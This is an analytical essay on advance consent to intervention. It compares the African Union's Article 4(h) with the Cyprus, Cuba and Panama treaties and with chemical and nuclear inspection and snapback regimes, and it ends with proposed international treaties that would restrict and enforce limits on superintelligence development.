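In February 2025 the Assembly called for five African experts to review the Union's peace and security system. Kenya's president, William Ruto, presented the results a year later. According to Amani Africa, they include a guideline for the PSC that would set "triggers" and thresholds and match them to possible responses, so that a warning would lead more predictably to action. Intervention would still not be automatic, because the PSC would choose the response and the Assembly would decide whether to use force.

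Amani Africa doubts that the guideline would help much. It argues that most African crises develop in public view, and that governments that favour prevention in principle become cautious once it concerns a particular country. The Union's record supports this. The ultimatum to Burundi was in effect a trigger, but the PSC did not act when the deadline passed. The PSC's deadline for a plan to protect civilians in Sudan lapsed in much the same way.

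A trigger might work better if it required the Assembly to meet rather than to intervene. For example, a finding by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights could oblige the Assembly to meet within two weeks and vote in public. Governments could still vote no, but they could no longer let a case lapse without taking a position.

Independent fact-finding has wide support among those who have studied the clause. Perez-Leon-Acevedo argues that the PSC and the Assembly would benefit from the African Commission's evidence when they consider intervention, and two of the Union's former peace officials have asked the PSC to make a formal determination on Sudan. Amani Africa points out that the PSC Protocol already provides for regular briefings by the African Commission, and that the Panel of the Wise, a group of eminent Africans who advise on preventing conflict, may speak out on its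 own initiative. It also proposes that candidates for the PSC publish an account of how they meet the membership criteria, a requirement that might have made Burundi's re-election in January 2016 more awkward.

Better fact-finding would have removed the most respectable reason for refusing to intervene in Darfur or Tigray, though it would not have produced an intervention in either. A quick finding could also protect a government from a false accusation. These benefits are enough to justify better fact-finding, particularly since it needs no new treaty.

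Excluding the accused government from the Assembly's vote would copy the rule the Peace and Security Council already applies. It would stop that government from blocking a consensus and from lobbying inside the room. The Assembly adopts its own rules of procedure, but those rules probably could not take away a vote the Constitutive Act gives to every member. Amending the Act would be more secure, but members have left the 2003 amendment unratified for more than twenty years. If they adopted the change and counted only the remaining 54 states, the majority needed for an intervention would fall from 37 votes to 36.

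## Cyprus, Cuba and Panama: treaties that let a stronger state intervene

An intervention under Article 4(h) needs the support of at least 37 governments, whereas some older treaties leave the decision to a single foreign government. Cyprus, Cuba and Panama each accepted such a treaty, and in each case a stronger state later sent in its army and cited treaty rights.

### What the guarantors of Cyprus may do

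Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960. About four-fifths of its people were Greek Cypriots, many of whom had wanted union with Greece. Most of the rest were Turkish Cypriots, whose leaders had favoured partition. The new constitution divided power between the two communities. In the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), Cyprus promised to respect that constitution and to allow neither union nor partition, and Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guaranteed the arrangement.

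Under Article IV, the three guarantors must first consult one another about any breach. If they cannot act jointly, each "reserves the right to take action", but only "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty created. No outside body decides whether a breach has occurred or when consultation has failed, so in practice each guarantor judges for itself.

The article does not say whether "action" includes military force. Turkey's reading has some logic, because a state needs no special right to send a protest note, so the guarantors presumably reserved something stronger. But that could have been a right to impose trade sanctions, and drafters who wanted to permit an invasion could have mentioned armed force. Kareklas (2022), in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, concludes that the treaty does not expressly grant a right of military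 intervention.

### The argument in the Security Council

Fighting between the two communities broke out in December 1963. By February 1964 Turkey had massed forces on the coast facing Cyprus, and the Cypriot foreign minister, Spyros Kyprianou, asked the guarantors in the Security Council whether they claimed a right to intervene militarily under Article IV. According to the UN Security Council's record of 27 February, Greece had said it had no such right. Turkey's representative had avoided the question, so Kyprianou read out what Turkey's foreign minister had told a conference in London. The minister had said that Turkey had already used its right of unilateral intervention, but had limited itself to one warning flight by five jets over Nicosia on 26 December.

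Kyprianou first pointed out that the treaty does not mention force. The parties had also agreed to register it with the UN, which he took as a sign that they meant it to comply with the UN Charter. He then argued that if Article IV did allow one state to invade another, it would be void, because the ban on force is a peremptory norm and the Charter prevails over other treaties. He relied on a 1963 draft by the International Law Commission for the rule that a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm. That rule is now the basis of the main objection to advance consent, but governments did not adopt it until 1969, in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

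Britain took a position in between. Its representative said that under Article IV a guarantor could act only after a breach, and only as far as necessary to restore the treaty's arrangements. But he saw nothing to suggest that such action "would necessarily be contrary" to the Charter, and he declined to discuss what he called hypothetical situations. British troops were already keeping order on the island, but he stressed that they had come at the Cypriot government's request and not under Article IV. Britain thus preferred to rely on consent given at the time, even though it had a treaty right as a guarantor.

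The Security Council did not rule on the article. In March it set up a peacekeeping force with Cyprus's consent and, in *Resolution 187 (1964)*, called on all UN members to refrain from threats and from action that could worsen the situation. Turkey prepared to invade in June but held back after US President Lyndon Johnson warned in a letter that its NATO allies might not defend it if the Soviet Union responded. The letter probably did more to delay an invasion than the legal argument over the article. In August Turkish aircraft bombed Greek Cypriot positions, and the Council, in *Resolution 193 (1964)*, repeated an urgent appeal to Turkey to stop.

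### July and August 1974

On 15 July 1974 Greece's military junta organised a coup against the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios, and replaced him with Nikos Sampson, who supported union with Greece. Greece, one of the three guarantors, had plainly broken the treaty. Makarios escaped and told the Security Council that Greece had invaded his country. He asked the Council for help but did not invite Turkish troops. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action. Britain declined, although it had troops at its own bases on the island. Turkey could then say that it had consulted, as Article IV requires.

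Turkish forces landed on 20 July. In a statement that Kareklas reproduces, Ecevit said Turkey was a co-guarantor "fulfilling her legal responsibility" and that the operation was "an act to put an end to invasion". He would not say whether Turkey meant to restore Makarios or whether it would withdraw once it controlled the island. These questions were important because Article IV permits action only to restore the arrangements of 1960.

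The same day, the Security Council unanimously demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention and asked for the withdrawal of foreign troops, except those present under international agreements. The exception presumably meant the small Greek and Turkish contingents that another treaty of 1960 allowed on the island, but the wording was awkward because Turkey claimed to be intervening under a treaty too.

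Three days later both Sampson and the Greek junta fell. In Nicosia, Glafcos Clerides became acting president, as the constitution provided. Turkey still held only a small part of the north, but after peace talks in Geneva broke down, it launched a second, larger offensive on 14 August and occupied about 36 per cent of the island. Well over 100,000 Greek Cypriots fled south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north. On 16 August the Council formally recorded its disapproval of the unilateral military actions, by eleven votes to none with three abstentions.

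Turkey had an arguable case for the first landing, because the treaty had been breached and several respected writers accepted intervention under a treaty right. Kareklas lists many jurists who did, mostly from before the UN Charter. Ian Brownlie, a leading British authority on the use of force, still held this view in 1963. Most lawyers nevertheless consider both offensives unlawful. The August offensive is indefensible even on Turkey's reading of Article IV, because the coup had already failed and the offensive produced the partition that the treaty forbids.

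In 1983 Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a separate state in the north, which only Turkey recognises. The Security Council called the declaration legally invalid and incompatible with the Treaty of Guarantee. The Council has never decided what "action" means in the treaty. More than fifty years after the invasion, Turkish troops are still on the island.

### Cuba under the Platt Amendment

American forces occupied Cuba after defeating Spain in 1898. In 1901 the US Congress passed the Platt Amendment. According to the State Department history *Milestones*, the amendment set eight conditions that Cuba had to accept before the United States would begin to withdraw its forces and transfer sovereignty. Cuba accepted them, and the two countries wrote them into a treaty on 22 May 1903.

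In the treaty, Cuba consented to American intervention to keep the country independent and to ensure that its government was "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* describes the treaty as an attempt to protect Cuba from foreign intervention. The treaty did keep other powers out, but it allowed intervention by the United States, the foreign power most likely to intervene. Almost any serious unrest endangers property, and the United States alone decided when a Cuban government was no longer adequate.

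The United States first used its right to intervene in Cuba three years later. President Tomás Estrada Palma had won re-election in a vote that his Liberal opponents considered fraudulent, and in August 1906 they rebelled. Estrada Palma asked Washington for troops and then resigned, leaving no successor. The US secretary of war, William Howard Taft, proclaimed a provisional government in September, and Americans ran the country until January 1909.

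The president had asked for the intervention, so it hardly went against the government's wishes. Many of the rebels also hoped that the Americans would come and order a new election. The clause had given both sides a reason to make the crisis worse. A government that could not win could ask for intervention instead of compromising, and its opponents, if they could not win an election, could threaten property to try to bring the Americans in.

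Later landings had less Cuban support. In 1912 President José Miguel Gómez protested when US marines landed during an uprising by black Cubans, and the US government replied that the landing was not an intervention. Marines returned during another election dispute in 1917, and some stayed until 1922.

A revolutionary government renounced the amendment in 1933. The United States refused to recognise that government and sent warships but did not land troops, and the government fell within months. President Franklin Roosevelt, who wanted better relations with Latin America, then agreed to a new treaty with its successor. Kareklas notes that this treaty, dated 29 May 1934, does not include the right to intervene. The United States kept its naval base at Guantánamo, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Cuba therefore got rid of the clause after 31 years, and only once the United States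 had agreed to give up the right.

### Panama and the canal

Panama's first treaty with the United States, also from 1903, let American forces restore order there, and they did so the following year. In 1977 the two countries signed two treaties to replace it. One required the United States to hand over the Panama Canal to Panama by the end of 1999. The other made the canal permanently neutral and has no end date.

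Panamanians approved both treaties in a referendum in October 1977. The following March, the US Senate attached a condition to the neutrality treaty, usually called the DeConcini reservation after the senator who proposed it. It allowed each country to take the steps it thought necessary if the canal closed or someone interfered with its operation, "including the use of military force in the Republic of Panama". After Panamanian protests, the Senate added another reservation saying that American action to keep the canal open must not become a right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. Panama's government did not hold a second referendum after the Senate's changes.

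By 1989 General Manuel Noriega ruled Panama through its armed forces. In May the opposition candidate, Guillermo Endara, evidently won an election, and Noriega had it annulled. Panamanian soldiers shot dead an American marine officer on 16 December, and four days later the United States invaded with more than 20,000 troops. President George H. W. Bush said the invasion was meant to protect American lives, defend democracy, fight drug trafficking and protect the integrity of the canal treaties. American officials also claimed self-defence and said that Endara had welcomed the invasion. He took the oath of office at a US base as it began.

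The treaty argument was the weakest of these. The canal was working normally before the invasion, and the invasion closed it for about a day. Removing a country's ruler is also interference in its internal affairs, which the second reservation excludes. Endara's approval was a better argument, although he had little chance to refuse. Senegal later made a similar argument about Adama Barrow in The Gambia.

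The United States, Britain and France vetoed a Security Council resolution criticising the invasion. On 29 December the UN General Assembly voted by 75 to 20, with 40 abstentions, to deplore the invasion as a flagrant violation of international law. The outcome was much less damaging than in Cyprus. Several hundred Panamanians died, but Endara governed until the next election, and Panama received the canal on schedule.

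### One government's decision or a vote of peers

| | Article 4(h) | Cyprus, 1960 | Cuba, 1903 | Panama, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Assembly, by consensus or two-thirds of all members | Any one guarantor, after consulting the others | The United States | The United States or Panama, each for itself |
| Who acts | The Union, with troops from its members | The guarantor that decides | The United States | The country that decides |
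| Whether the duty is mutual | Yes, every member is exposed to intervention | No, Cyprus has no such right against the guarantors | No | Only on paper, because the clause covers force in Panama alone |
| How free the consent was | Each state chose to ratify, but refusing meant staying outside the Union | Part of the price of independence | A condition for ending a military occupation | The referendum came before the Senate added the clause |

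Whether Cyprus consented freely is disputed. A legal opinion on the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs website argues that Greek Cypriots could negotiate the final treaties thoroughly, since a committee with a Greek Cypriot member spent fifteen months on them. But Greece and Turkey had settled the main terms between themselves in Zurich in February 1959, before that committee existed. By the opinion's own account, the committee changed the wording of the Treaty of Guarantee only slightly.

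In Cyprus, Cuba and Panama, the government that decided whether to intervene had its own army and a strong interest in intervening, so it did not have to persuade anyone else. It also judged for itself what the treaty allowed. The words "sole aim" in Article IV of the Cyprus treaty are as strict as anything in Article 4(h), but they did not prevent the August offensive. Under Article 4(h), a president who wanted to occupy part of a neighbouring country would need the votes of 36 other governments, most of which would gain nothing from it.

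The same vote also protects governments that are committing atrocities, and presidents are warier of supporting an intervention because their own countries could be subject to one. American senators did not have to worry that Panama would intervene in the United States. The choice therefore seems to be between a clause that one state can use alone, and so abuse, and one whose safeguards against abuse also make it hard to use.

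Three cases are weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly since they are well known because the interventions took place. A fair test would also include single-state clauses that nobody used. The stronger states might well have intervened without a treaty, as the United States did when it occupied Haiti in 1915. Turkey had a threatened community to protect and did not want Greece to control an island 70 kilometres from its coast. The cases do show that a treaty right gave these governments a legal argument and that its written limits did not restrain them.

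A clause that lets a single state intervene does not make intervention certain either. Britain and Greece had the same right as Turkey under Article IV, and neither used it in 1974. The United States kept its troops on their ships in 1933, when it still had its rights under the Platt Amendment. There is even less evidence on collective clauses, because Article 4(h) has never come to a vote and ECOWAS did not intervene in Niger despite the lower threshold in its protocol.

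## Weapons treaties: inspections and sanctions agreed in advance

The Treaty of Guarantee let a single government decide that Cyprus had broken its terms and send in its own army. Some weapons agreements also let one government trigger a response, but international inspectors then visit the suspected site, or all UN members apply sanctions. These agreements deal with a state's technical programmes, so they are a closer model than Article 4(h) for proposals to verify AI development.

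Two of these agreements also reverse the usual order of voting. Under Article 4(h), the Union intervenes only if the Assembly decides to. Under these two, action goes ahead unless a body votes in time to stop it, so members who are absent or undecided help the state that wants action.

### Inspections that a state may not refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects the sites they declare. Because a government would be unlikely to declare a secret weapons plant, the treaty also provides for challenge inspections.

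Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand an inspection of any place that another member controls, and the accused state "shall permit" it. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within twelve hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members (31) vote to do so because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The threshold stays at 31 even if the accused state has a seat on the Council, so excluding that state makes the inspection harder to stop.

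The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable. The accused state gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It may propose a different perimeter for the site, as long as this includes the whole requested area. If the state and the inspectors still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the state's perimeter stands. The state must let the inspectors into the requested area within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

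Four and a half days is long enough to remove documents or a few drums of chemicals, but probably not to remove every trace from a factory. Meanwhile, the inspectors may take samples around the perimeter and check vehicles that leave, but they may not search people or private cars. Inside, the state can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to some of the buildings, which they choose. It must then try to address their suspicions in another way. Governments with military secrets would probably not have accepted the inspections without these protections.

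### Why no state has asked for one

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and there is no public record of a request since. Members have often had suspicions without requesting one. In 2000, for example, the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent but did not ask for an inspection. Stricker (2026), in *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, writes that the United States, Israel and several allies still believe Iran has a chemical weapons programme.

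Members also chose milder steps in 2026. In February, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned in prison with the neurotoxin epibatidine. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wanted a formal investigation in Russia, OPCW members had so far made statements, asked Moscow for clarification and kept Russia from co-chairing the Executive Council. On 5 March the five governments jointly requested clarification, which obliges a state to reply within ten days, and Russia replied in eight. France sent the Council a further letter on 4 May, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records.

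Sudan is a similar case. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government expressed particular concern about reports of chemical weapons there, but asked only that the Sudanese government publish its own investigation.

In April 2018, after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, Syria, the United States, France and Britain bombed three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. They fired 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research centre near Damascus. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden 2020) argues that governments that knew enough to bomb Barzah also knew enough to request an inspection. They did know enough to file a request, but they also wanted to punish Syria and deter further attacks, and an inspection would have done little to achieve either.

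Greengarden thinks governments can overcome most of the reasons they hesitate to request inspections. One reason is that a request must include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose intelligence sources. Greengarden replies that thousands of videos from Syria had already made the evidence public. But those videos showed attacks and their victims, while an inspection request must say where the weapons are, which governments often know only from spies or intercepted messages.

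The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. Greengarden suggests that several governments make the request together and expects the Council to block any retaliatory request as frivolous. That would be harder than Greengarden expects, because the same voting rule applies to honest and spiteful requests. The Council would need 31 votes to stop a request from Syria, so the request would go ahead if just 11 members did not vote against it.

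An inspection might also find nothing, and the accused government would then claim that the OPCW had cleared it. OPCW teams had visited Barzah twice in 2017, under a separate Council decision, and saw nothing that broke the treaty. Syria knew about the first visit 38 days ahead, and the team did not inspect every area. Greengarden notes that the accusing government can request another inspection as often as it likes, provided it has grounds. After a clean report, though, it would find it harder to persuade others that it had them.

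Members also disagree about whether they must try consultation before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have said that members must exhaust it first. The European Union disagrees, and the text supports its view, since the negotiators changed "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible".

Governments had an even stronger power to demand inspections in Syria. When Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under the threat of American strikes, the Council told the OPCW to inspect any site that a member linked to the Syrian programme, unless the OPCW's director-general thought this unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not stop such an inspection. Nobody invoked this power either, according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute. Law alone therefore does not explain the silence. Governments seem to have feared the political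 risks, and a badly handled inspection could have damaged the procedure.

Instead, the OPCW negotiated missions to Syria with the Syrian government, so their terms depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and critics could more easily accuse the missions of bias. The OPCW has also worked in Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom at those states' request. Germany (2026) cited three such visits as confirmation that riot-control agents, which the treaty bans in warfare, had been used on Ukrainian positions. Like the African Union in Darfur, the OPCW has relied on consent given case by case, even though its members had already consented by treaty.

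Many members are not ready to receive inspectors. In May 2025, 51 states had not designated an entry point, and 107 had supplied no information on the radio frequencies inspectors could use, although the treaty requires both. These gaps could delay an inspection that depends on speed, though they wouldn't entitle a state to refuse it.

### Romania's invitation and North Korea's refusal

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept these checks in separate safeguards agreements. If the agency thinks routine inspections and a state's explanations are inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, including at places the state has not declared.

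Under this power, the agency must consult the state and can get access to additional places only "in agreement with" it. If the matter is essential and urgent, the agency's Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments, can call on the state to comply without delay. The state must then do so, but the inspectors still cannot enter unless it lets them in.

Romania's own government asked for a special inspection on 29 April 1992 because it had discovered secret laboratory work under the former regime of Nicolae Ceaușescu, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). The old regime had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council for information. The new government had good reason to expose its predecessor's conduct, so the case is little evidence of how a suspected government would behave.

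North Korea was a test case. Its safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, according to the *Report dated 16 September 1993 by the Director General*, written by Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA. North Korea declared its plutonium in May, but the agency's analysis suggested that there was more. Nuclear waste at two undeclared sites could have shown how much, according to the IAEA's own history of the case.

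At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December, Blix asked to visit a building that his officials had seen in September and a site that North Korea had since covered and landscaped. The IAEA record of his remarks shows that he was taking up an earlier North Korean invitation and not yet demanding a special inspection. North Korea refused, saying that the buildings were military. Blix then formally demanded a special inspection, which North Korea also refused.

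The United States thought the case important enough to share some of its intelligence, and on 25 February 1993 the Board backed Blix after seeing American satellite photographs of the sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. The Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April (IAEA) and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider, with thirteen votes in favour and China and Pakistan abstaining (United Nations).

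North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect, after talks with the United States. A 1994 agreement froze its known plutonium production but postponed the inspection of the two sites, and that inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The demand still had some effect, because North Korea's refusal drew wide attention to the missing plutonium and led to a deal that limited its plutonium production for eight years. But the inspectors never saw the waste, and the right to withdraw gave North Korea a strong bargaining position. A state that leaves the African Union remains bound for a year, compared with three months under the NPT. The longer period would help in a legal argument but would not make the state more willing to admit inspectors or soldiers.

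### Turning the veto round

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which also set out a procedure, which diplomats call snapback, for bringing six earlier resolutions against Iran back into force.

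Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days to continue the sanctions relief, the Council's president had to do so. If the Council did not adopt one within thirty days, the old measures returned automatically.

New sanctions normally need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China can block them alone. Under Resolution 2231, the Council instead voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. A resolution to continue it also needed nine votes and no veto, so Britain, France or the United States could defeat it alone. Russia could not use its veto to preserve the relief, because a veto would only defeat the resolution continuing it.

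Iran accepted this procedure when it accepted the deal, but warned in the text that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. Iran's consent mattered politically but was not legally necessary, since the Council can impose sanctions on any UN member without its agreement. The advance consent of Russia and China was more important, because they voted for a resolution that took away their power to protect Iran from renewed sanctions.

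The United States was the first to try to use the procedure. It had left the deal in 2018 but argued in August 2020 that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members did not accept this, and the Council's president took no action on the American notice. The United States declared the sanctions restored in September, but almost nobody applied them, and the next US administration withdrew the claim. The procedure was automatic only if other governments accepted that the state invoking it had the right to.

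### August and September 2025

By 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level for weapons and far above the deal's ceiling of 3.67 per cent. In June Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to delay snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 28 August they decided that Iran had not met these conditions and notified the Council.

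South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency in September, put forward the required resolution to continue the sanctions relief. On 19 September, only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, with nine members against and two abstentions. It was five votes short, so its opponents did not need a veto. Under the ordinary procedure, the same nine members could have formed a majority for new sanctions, but Russia and China would have vetoed them.

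On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on steps towards new inspections, but the three European governments considered the agreement insufficient. On 26 September, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension for diplomacy, and their proposal also received four votes. The old resolutions came back into force the following evening, New York time. They ban arms sales to Iran and help for its nuclear and missile programmes, order asset freezes and require Iran to stop enriching uranium.

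Iran, Russia and China say that none of this had legal effect. They argue that the Europeans had failed to keep their own promises of economic relief after the United States left the deal, and had not properly completed its dispute procedure. The Europeans answer that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were plain. The text of Resolution 2231 supports the Europeans, since a participant need only believe there has been significant non-performance to send a notice. The Council should take account of the views of the states involved, but the resolution gives nobody the power to reject a notice because the sender has also fallen short.

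On 18 October 2025, the day Resolution 2231 was due to expire, the three governments wrote to the UN that all the resolution's provisions had ended. If the snapback was valid, the old sanctions continue with no end date; otherwise, they ended permanently that day.

### Sanctions without agreement on enforcement

Snapback restored the sanctions but could not make governments enforce them. The EU and the United Kingdom reimposed their own measures within two days, and Turkey froze assets soon afterwards. Russia said it did not recognise the sanctions, and China also rejected them. Before 2016 a committee of Council members, helped by a panel of experts, had overseen the sanctions. Such committees decide by consensus, so Russia and China, which opposed reviving this one, could obstruct the enforcement of sanctions they had been unable to stop by a vote.

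Enforcement therefore depends on individual governments, and those most useful to Iran are among the least willing to cooperate. The restored UN resolutions also do not ban purchases of Iranian oil, most of which was going to China. But banks, insurers and shipping companies in countries that apply the resolutions have to be more careful about dealing with Iran.

The UN sanctions restored by snapback did not bring Iran back into compliance. Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three European capitals and said that the Cairo arrangement no longer applied. In November 2025 the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. Its Board demanded an account "without delay", and Iran responded by formally ending the arrangement. Bombing, distrust of Washington and domestic politics also influenced Iran's conduct, so snapback alone does not explain the failure.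 But the same resolutions had not stopped Iran from enriching when they were first in force. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Economic pressure, much of it from separate American and European sanctions, later helped bring it to a deal.

### What the default can explain

| | Article 4(h) | Challenge inspection | Special inspection | Snapback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody votes | No intervention | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection without the state's agreement | Sanctions return after thirty days |
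| Needed to trigger it | Consensus or 37 of 55 states | One state | The IAEA, with Board support if the state refuses | One participant in the deal |
| How the target can block it | It can vote and lobby in the Assembly, or fight the troops | It has no vote, but can limit access or refuse illegally | It can refuse access, in breach of its agreement | It has no vote, and its allies need nine votes and no veto |
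| Cost to whoever triggers it | Troops, money, possible war and a precedent | Exposed intelligence, retaliation or a clean result for the target | The target may end cooperation or leave the treaty | The threat is used up, and the target may end cooperation |

Snapback could not have succeeded legally without the default, because Russia and China would have vetoed the sanctions. But the default alone does not explain why the three European countries decided to act. Challenge inspections have had a similar default since 1997, and nobody has requested one. In January 2020 the three countries accused Iran of breaking the deal, but they waited more than five years before using snapback.

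The Europeans' right to use it was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and Russia and China could have vetoed any replacement. Waiting had previously preserved the threat, but waiting past that date would have ended it. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention faces no such deadline and can always delay a request until the evidence is better.

The three governments could also be surer of the result than a government that requests a challenge inspection, which cannot know what the inspectors will find or whether they will be let in. Once the thirty days had passed, the three could apply the sanctions at their own borders and banks without Iran's cooperation. Snapback has been used only once, which is too little evidence to separate the effects of the deadline, the default and the certainty of the result, but the default alone was clearly not enough.

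A default would therefore do more for some African Union measures than for others. If Article 4(h) had required intervention in Burundi unless the Assembly voted against it, the silence of most governments in January 2016 would have counted in favour of MAPROBU. But governments would still have had to supply the troops, who could still have faced resistance from Burundi's army. Automatic sanctions would be easier, because each member could apply them on its own territory. An automatic inquiry would fall in between. Investigators could collect testimony from refugees and study satellite images without the government's permission, but Ethiopia kept the African Commission's investigators out of Tigray in 2021, and a different voting rule would not have let them in.

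## Whether states would accept intervention against their own AI programmes

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would apply inspections, sanctions and even force to AI development. No government has adopted one, but the drafts are useful for judging what a state would have to agree to. The most detailed draft goes further than Article 4(h).

### What the drafts would allow

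That draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. MIRI expects a catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same fifteen articles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote in a July 2026 conference version that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

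The main trigger is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the computing process that gives a model its abilities. The draft forbids training with more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². States would also have to move into monitored facilities any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, since each performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. The draft would also ban some research, because better methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model.

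An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make decisions unanimously. A state that suspected another of a breach could ask for an explanation, and the other state would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and give the explanation within five days. If the Council called for a challenge inspection, the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a breach, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

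Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Under Article XII of the draft, any party may take them alone, without the Council's recommendation, if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is doing or about to do forbidden work towards superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for regime change, and it must stop once the threat has gone. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

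The parties give their advance consent in a paragraph of the same article, where they agree not to regard measured Protective Actions as provocative, retaliate against them, or treat them as aggression.

| | Against the United States or China | Against another party | Against a state outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Needs the accused government's own vote | Needs American and Chinese agreement | The state has no duty to open the site |
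| Formal finding of a breach | Needs the accused government's own vote | Needs American and Chinese agreement | No procedure |
| Cyber or military action | Any one party may act | Any one party may act | Any one party may act |

The top two rows follow from the unanimity rule, because the articles on inspections and disputes do not exclude an accused Council member from the vote. China could apparently veto an inspection in China, and the United States could veto a finding that it had cheated. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took their inspections, bars both accuser and accused from voting. The draft's collective procedure is weakest against the two states with the leading programmes, so other parties would have to use their own sanctions or force. Each party would then judge the evidence for itself, as the guarantors of Cyprus did. The later review would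 not restrain the two powers much, since the Council could condemn an American strike only if the United States voted to do so.

The draft does have a better safeguard for declared sites. A permitted training run above the lower threshold would need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the agreement's technical staff could pause it. They would already be there if a suspicion arose, so they would not have to ask for entry.

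Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which concerns armed attacks, but a training run is hard to describe as one. Advance consent might provide a legal basis for acting against states that join the agreement, but not against states that never joined. Lawyers who reject advance consent under Article 4(h) would reject it here for the same reason. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite for force include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and in none of these did the attackers rely on the target's consent.

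A party may leave this agreement on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger. During that year, it must disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or hand them over. Leaving would end its consent to intervention, but other parties would still be allowed to attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A state that leaves the African Union, by contrast, is no longer exposed to intervention under Article 4(h).

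Other proposals would require less of states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends strict oversight above a computing threshold, with an international network of AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A state would be consenting to an order to stop, which its own authorities would presumably have to carry out. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous development, borrowing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

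*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that does not depend on consent. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the AI powers are already in this position.

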